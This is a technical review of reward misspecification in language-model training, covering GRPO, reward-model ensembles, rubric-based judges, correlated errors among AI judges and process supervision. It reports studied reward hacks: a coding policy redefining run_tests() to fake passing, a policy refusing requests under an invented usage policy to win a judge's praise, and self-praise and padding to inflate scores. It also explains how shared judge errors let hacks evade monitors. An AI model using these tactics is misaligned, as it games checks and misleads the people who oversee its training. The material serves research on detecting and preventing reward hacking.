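# Combining Learned Reward Models, Process Supervision and AI-Assisted Oversight Against Reward Misspecification

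## What reward misspecification is, and three partial remedies

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward developers use to train an AI model and what they want it to do. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Companies train large language models this way to write software, solve mathematical problems and answer questions helpfully. Nobody has a formula for good software or a helpful answer, so developers reward something measurable that usually goes with it, such as a passed test or a human rater's approval. Models in training often find outputs that raise the reward without having the quality developers want, which researchers call reward hacking.

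Developers have three partial remedies for reward misspecification. They can train a separate model on human or AI judgements and use its scores as the reward, evaluate the steps that lead to a result as well as the result itself, and use capable AI models to help check the work. The argument for combining these remedies is that each covers something the others leave out. It is harder to determine whether a combination still works after a model has been trained extensively against it.

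### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. In each round of training, a program draws several answers to the same prompt from the policy, scores them, and changes the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. The next round draws answers from the changed policy.

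To decide what counts as "better", many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration during training, ranks among the most widely used algorithms for language models. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others in its group:

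advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a policy writes 16 programs for one problem, and each earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If four pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about +3.87 and each failing program's is about −0.26, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

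Basic GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (word fragment) of an answer, regardless of which part earned the reward. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. It has many variants, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists one that drops the division by the standard deviation and another that computes a separate advantage for each part of a multi-part reward.

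### Misspecification and hacking in a coding task

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a training environment with a deliberate loophole. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes solutions to programming problems. It earns a reward of 3.0 for passing the unit tests, which compare a program's results with the correct ones, and 0.5 for code that compiles. The environment runs the tests by calling a function named run_tests(), which the model's code can redefine. The model can therefore earn the reward for a correct solution with a program that returns nonsense, as long as the program also defines a run_tests() that only prints "All tests passed!"

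If 15 honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one program passes by overwriting the tests, the formula, with rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, gives the overwriting program an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt −0.26. The update makes overwriting more likely and honest attempts less likely, because no term in the formula depends on how a program passed.

The reward is misspecified because it is given for a report of success, while the developers want a program that solves the problem. This mismatch exists before training starts. Reward hacking happens when the policy exploits the mismatch to get high reward instead of doing the task as intended. A misspecified reward can stay harmless for a long time, since training only reinforces answers that the policy happens to produce.

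*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the order that the true objective would. A reward that is always twice too large is not misspecified by this definition, and GRPO cancels the factor anyway when it divides by the standard deviation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three ways to get the order wrong, using the example of a traffic controller meant to keep commutes short and driving smooth. The controller's reward may give too little weight to harsh acceleration (misweighting), measure average speed instead of commute time (a wrong choice of concept), or monitor only part of the road network (wrong scope). A test suite that checks only a few inputs also has the wrong scope.

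Overwriting the tests is an example of what *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls reward tampering, where the model interferes with the process that computes the reward. The paper contrasts this with reward gaming, where the process runs as designed but gives a high score to bad work, as when a program contains memorised answers to the visible tests. Better software isolation would close the run_tests() loophole completely, without a learned evaluator, but it would not prevent memorised answers. Developers also can only close the loopholes they know of.

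*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal answer to whether a carefully designed reward can omit some details and still be safe to optimise. The paper calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the first reward and lowers the second. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal value. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, that reward and the owner's true reward form an unhackable pair. If its reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter.

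That example allows only a handful of fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose randomly among actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and where two linear functions point in different directions, some change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative, and the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists. Experiments are needed to find out how often training leads policies to such changes, and how fast.

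Experimenters also need to define what counts as a hack. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) judges the whole policy, which has hacked if optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting policy. Wong and colleagues instead count individual responses that exploit the loophole. A policy that overwrites the tests on hard problems but improves on easy ones could be hacking under the second definition but not the first, so hacking rates from different papers do not always measure the same thing.

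### Origins

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out reward hacking as a general research problem, though designers of learning systems knew of such failures long before language models. In one example, an office-cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. The paper linked the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The paper also described scalable oversight, the problem of training a model when a proper evaluation, such as a user's inspection over several hours, is impractical to repeat for every example. It suggested that combining several rewards, by averaging them or taking the lowest, might make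 them harder to hack, but warned that some bad behaviours might still score well on all of them.

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward could be learned from a manageable amount of human judgement. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no one had a usable reward formula.

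This works as long as people can tell which clip is better. For cases where they cannot, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train an assistant on a simpler task, use it to help evaluate a more capable model, and repeat the process. For example, a person judging a model that writes novels might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it, but left open whether an assistant's small errors would grow from one round to the next.

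### What each remedy covers

A learned reward model, as in the backflip experiment, can score qualities that nobody can write a test for. In software these include readable structure and an honest account of what the program does. A reviewer who compares a real solution with one that overwrites its tests will prefer the real one, and a reward model trained on enough such pairs can give the fake a low score even though it "passes". But the model learns whatever predicts approval in its data. Human raters tend to favour longer answers, and Wang and colleagues describe how policies then learn to pad their answers. A single score for a complete answer also doesn't show which part was good.

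Process supervision, which is feedback on the individual steps leading to a result, supplies that information. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so a valid derivation and a lucky guess that reach the same answer get the same reward. DeepSeekMath tested a variant of GRPO that replaces the single score with a score for each step, given by a learned process reward model. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so a bad step lowers the advantage of tokens in that step and earlier ones, but not later ones. In the coding task, a reviewer could mark the new definition of run_tests() as a bad step regardless of the test results. Process supervision needs steps to assess, however, and Wong and colleagues trained their model without a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which leaves only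 the code itself. Written steps can also mislead, and Wang and colleagues cite process-supervised models whose steps look sound but have no bearing on the answer.

Learned reward models and process supervision both depend on the overseer's ability to notice what is wrong, which AI assistance is meant to improve. A tired reviewer may miss three bad lines at the end of a long program. A critic, a model that points out flaws for a human or another model to check, can draw attention to them. A judge, a language model that evaluates an output in words and scores it, can examine every answer in a training run, which human reviewers could not do. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to hardcode answers or edit test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases, and extra tests that the agents had not seen added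 very little. This is encouraging evidence about detection, but it comes from a benchmark in which the agents had not trained against the judge. An AI judge also misses some kinds of flaws, and a policy trained on its scores can learn to produce them.

In practice the remedies overlap. A process reward model is a learned reward model, and developers often get its training labels from a judge. Two signals that come from the same judge may share its mistakes, which is the correlated failure that Amodei and colleagues warned about.

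### What it means to hold up under pressure

An evaluator that works on today's outputs can fail later for three different reasons, and experiments that test one say little about the others.

The amount of optimisation is one factor that affects how much harm a misspecified reward does. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. The period of training in which measured reward rises and true quality falls is called overoptimisation. Developers can postpone it by stopping earlier or by keeping the policy closer to its reference copy, but the policy then learns less.

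When a policy adapts to its evaluator's particular errors, the pattern of those errors matters more than their number. An evaluator might catch 90% of the programs that overwrite their tests. If the other 10% escape at random, the policy can't improve its chances by writing the hack differently, and overwriting succeeds one time in ten. If the programs that escape are those with a reassuring comment above the fake function, the policy can learn to add the comment every time, and the share caught falls towards zero even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Wong and colleagues found that simulated evaluators with random errors restrained hacking at least as well as realistic ones of equal or higher measured accuracy. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well an evaluator will restrain hacking during training. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers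 finally sounds the alarm*, describes the same danger in current models, which sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

The remaining pressure comes from a policy that is more capable than its evaluator. In an early test of the effects of added capability, Pan and colleagues studied nine flawed rewards in simulated traffic, epidemic control, glucose monitoring and an Atari game. Five of the nine led to a fall in the true reward, and in four of those the fall came suddenly as the models grew. In one traffic task that rewarded average speed, small models learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. These rewards were fixed formulas, so the experiment shows a stronger policy finding a better exploit, but it doesn't test a judge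 who cannot follow the policy's work. More labels of the same quality would not help such a judge, since they would contain the same misunderstanding. Christiano expects this to become the normal case. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, in October 2026 he called learning from human feedback "extremely difficult to scale" and predicted that people would soon have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

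## Learned reward models, alone and in ensembles

Developers train a reward model on comparisons in which people or an AI model choose the better of two answers. Training a policy on the resulting scores then favours the answers that the reward model overrates most.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual method assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

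probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its word-predicting output with a single number, and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons:

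loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice)

If the model scores the rater's choice two points above the alternative, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the choice two points below, the loss is 2.13, and the update pushes the two scores towards the right order.

Nothing in this loss refers to the rater's reasons, which is how a habit such as favouring longer answers gets into the score.

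The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. This shift is harmless with a single reward model, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. It becomes a problem when developers compare scores from several reward models, each with its own arbitrary zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

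### Maximising the score, with a penalty for drift

The policy then learns to maximise the reward model's score minus the penalty for drifting from its reference copy, usually the policy as it was before training:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, taken over answers the policy now writes. An answer whose probability rises from 1% to 20% contributes log 20, or about 3.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The coefficient β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

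This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small β therefore exaggerates small differences in reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which a model can give three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but overrates the rare third answer because of a spurious feature. Suppose that it scores the three answers 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula then gives these results:

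| Policy | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Trained with β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy mostly moves from the mediocre answer to the good one, and quality rises. With the weaker penalty, it moves to the overrated answer, so the reward keeps rising while quality falls below its starting level. A test on the original answers would have shown little wrong with this reward model because it errs on only one answer in fifty.

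### How overoptimisation grows

Measuring this rise and fall with human raters would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its judgments as the truth. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

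They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed two different curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

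reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

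Larger proxies reached higher peak gold reward. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This effect of policy size is milder than the sudden failures that Pan and colleagues saw as their agents grew, though two policy sizes are limited evidence. The KL penalty did not improve gold reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop earlier, although the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

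Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the proxy's errors were pure noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the true reward. The true reward rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

Noise of this kind wastes optimisation effort but never lowers the gold reward. The gold reward did fall in the experiments, so the proxies must have had other kinds of error, such as errors that grow in unusual answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise argues that an imperfect reward can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a rise and then a fall, depending on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

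Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold reward. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent the decline in performance.

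### Overoptimisation in current models

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

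where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. They then varied M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward followed the square root of log M very closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though plain log M fitted almost as well.

More labelling brings small returns. The rule implies that K should grow in step with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra drift. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would increase them by about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, so the rule still needs to be tested in full reinforcement learning.

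Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did run full training, and their results cast doubt on the gold-model design. They used scores from a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, to train two types of smaller judges: one that output a score immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning first. After training, both types agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set.

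When the judges were used as rewards, policies trained against those without reasoning showed the familiar pattern of training reward rising while the gold judge's score fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge, but one earned its high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. This worked even though the gold judge's instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. On a public benchmark with a different judge, the same strategy gave this small model, Llama-3.1-8B, a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing.

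A falling gold score is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, but when the gold evaluator is another language model, a rising score is only weak evidence against it.

### Judges and rubrics

In medicine, science and other fields where many answers can be acceptable, much of this work has passed from reward models with a single output to judges with a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a formula combines the marks. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criteria with negative weights describe faults:

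reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights, ignoring signs

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for explaining a drug interaction and −2 for recommending a dose. An answer that advises urgent care, recommends no dose and omits the interaction scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, where the 2 is credit for avoiding the penalty. Developers can see which criterion lost the answer points, unlike with a single score. However, the policy gets the other 0.3 whenever the judge marks the interaction as explained, whether or not the answer explains it.

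Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

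With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of what the policy was learning to get credit for was false. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

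The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of false credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim.

Better judging also cannot fix a rubric that omits something important. Strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared the same answers without it. The trained policy's answers covered more points but had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded including content.

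Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

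### Planting a bias to see how a policy finds it

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted biases one at a time. An ordinary judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular layout. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned from the combined score with GRPO, while the researchers tracked the ordinary judge's score separately.

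The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The runs differed greatly in when this started:

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score after training | Score after training without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Medical advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
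| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio near 1 means the feature was about equally common in both. A ratio near 0.5 means it was more common in bad answers, so the ordinary reward for quality discouraged it. Biases with low ratios still took over, but hundreds of steps later. A short test run can therefore miss a bias, since a policy that looks honest at step 300 might start praising itself at step 460.

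Self-praise was the slowest hack to appear and did the most harm. Training with this bias left the model below its untrained scores of 42.8 on the medical benchmark and 31.7 on instruction following. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an AI judge, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following task scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to this style.

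Once a hack began, its frequency usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The layout bias was the exception because the policy's ability limited it. When asked directly for the layout, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A more capable policy would presumably have fewer such limits. The experiments used planted biases with a fixed bonus and one small policy, so the step numbers won't carry over to other systems. The link between early odds ratios and later hacking is more likely to hold, since it appeared with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

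Two recent remedies change the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria at each training step, but removes the same ones for every answer to a prompt so that the answers remain comparable. A template that satisfies only a few particular criteria then earns a high reward less reliably. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training. Neither method would remove a judge's tendency to favor answers that contain self-praise, which can affect its scores on any criterion.

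### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble puts into practice Amodei and colleagues' idea of combining several rewards. It scores every answer with several reward models and merges the scores, which helps if each model has its own peculiar errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to do so:

mean: the average of the scores

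minimum: the lowest score

mean minus variance: the average − c × the variance of the scores

The constant c sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose five models all give an honest answer 0.2. A bad answer gets −1 from four models and 6 from the fifth, which has a flaw that the answer exploits. The bad answer's mean is 0.4, so averaging ranks it above the honest one. Its minimum is −1, and the third rule with c = 0.5 gives it −3.5, so both of these rules rank the honest answer higher. If all five models share the flaw and give the bad answer 6, its mean and minimum are both 6, the variance is zero, and every rule ranks the bad answer higher.

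Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five models had the same data and pretrained base, and differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. With best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 samples, but the simple mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

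Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but stopped it only when a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) was added. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which held back learning and lowered the final score. In these experiments, combining the ensemble with the penalty worked better than using either alone.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them separate differences that arise in pretraining from those that arise later. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining were each used to pick the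 best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining made more of the same errors, and tended to overrate the answers the others scored highest.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, the summaries they chose beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared one pretrained base and 85.3% for single reward models. They also led to overoptimisation least often during reinforcement learning.

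Some hacks still got through because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. The share of assistant answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and dropped their numbers. Human raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and had shown no preference for lists, but training pushed both features to extremes. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the models disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. When they do, their scores agree, so a variance penalty subtracts almost nothing.

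The studies differ in ways that help to explain their results. Coste and colleagues took their labels from one reward model, so their proxies had a simpler target than human opinion. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, and found more reward hacking with the one that had not been trained on the ensemble's preference data. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can share its errors, and its scores will then make the ensemble appear to work.

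Developers tend to use less varied ensembles because they take less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own low-compute design, lists several shortcuts, such as adding multiple output layers to one model, training small add-on modules, or averaging the parameters of several models into one. It cites evidence that add-on modules resist reward hacking better than multiple output layers. This fits the general pattern that more varied ensembles are more resistant, since the modules let the members differ more.

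### The arithmetic of shared errors

The same reasoning applies to a panel of judges. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of hacks, and a hack earns its reward only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of hacks earn their reward.

If half of each judge's misses share one cause, such as a confident closing summary that fools all three, that cause alone lets 5% of hacks through. Each judge also misses about 5.3% of the remaining hacks, which brings its total to 10%. If these other misses are independent, all three judges make them together on only about 0.01% of hacks. The panel therefore misses about 5% of hacks, fifty times as many as before, although no judge has become less accurate. A fourth judge with the same weakness would hardly change the result.

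Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.47, so the three judges provide about as much information as 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this effective number above 1/ρ.

### How much language models share their errors

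Judges on real panels tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. People often disagree on questions like these, so the error rates may be higher than on clearer tasks.

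Better judges make fewer errors, but their errors are more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well judges pick the better of two answers. Ten judges built from small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. By this measure, the assumption that judges share half of their misses is not pessimistic.

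Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs of frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models 0.40. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for the three frontier models alone on the same questions. The small judges made independent errors, but many more of them. A panel that has to catch rare hacks might still gain from their independence even if its average accuracy falls, but these benchmarks do not test this.

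The link between capability and shared errors had appeared earlier. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, noted that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. They therefore designed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

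This version of the similarity measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend in a leaderboard of 349 models.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without a list of correct solutions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. When a developer uses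 one model as both policy and judge, the judge is likely to accept many of the mistakes that the policy is most inclined to make.

Overlap varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, as a share of the cases where at least one was wrong. In four example pairs, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. Developers can therefore look for a second judge that is more likely to catch what the first one misses, but they need to measure how often both miss the same known hacks, because they can't infer this from brand names or accuracy scores. Overlap may be lower still between evaluators that use different evidence, such as unit tests and a judge.

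All these measurements describe answers that no policy had optimised to please the judges. The same caution applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel, because an exploit that fooled any of its three members did not count. Training then makes the missed cases more frequent. Suppose the same hacks escape the panel every time, an escaping hack earns a reward of 1 and a caught one earns 0, and β is 0.2. The formula for the best policy makes each escaping hack e^5, or about 148, times as likely relative to a caught one. If 5% of hacks escaped before training, 89% escape afterwards. If the judges' errors were independent and 0.1% of hacks escaped before training, 13% would escape afterwards, or 96% with a weaker penalty (β = 0.1).

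Independent errors thus make the first successful hack much harder to find, though they do not make a panel safe against unlimited optimisation. If one answer in ten is a hack, a batch of 1,000 answers contains about five hacks that escape the judges that share a weakness, and training begins to reinforce them at once. With independent errors, a hack escapes all three judges only about once in ten batches.

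## Process supervision: rewarding the steps as well as the result

Most research on process reward models concerns mathematics, where a solution divides naturally into lines and people can check each one.

### From step labels to a score

Developers usually train the policy to write one step per line, so that a program can split the solution at the line breaks. Each step then needs a label. People can mark each step as right or wrong, or a program can cut the solution off after a step, have a model finish it many times, and record how often the finished versions reach the known answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out that the first method takes a lot of human labour and the second takes a lot of computation. A language model then learns to predict the labels, and after each step it outputs the probability that the step is correct.

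Suppose that a 64-litre tank contains 16 litres, and a model has to work out what percentage of it is full. It writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Cancelling the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64 leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 0.25.
4. 0.25 × 100 = 25.
5. The tank is 25% full.

Step 2 is nonsense that happens to give the right value, so an outcome reward gives the solution full marks. Suppose that a process reward model gives step 2 a score of 0.1 and every other step 0.9. To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores. The table compares three rules on this solution, on a padded copy that restates the question in five extra lines (each scoring 0.9), and on a sound solution with three steps:

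| Solution | Outcome reward | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, 5 steps | 1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Flawed and padded, 10 steps | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Sound, 3 steps | 1 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The product estimates the probability that every step is correct and falls a little with each added step. The minimum depends only on the worst step. Both rank the sound solution first, but the sum ranks it last because every harmless line adds to the total.

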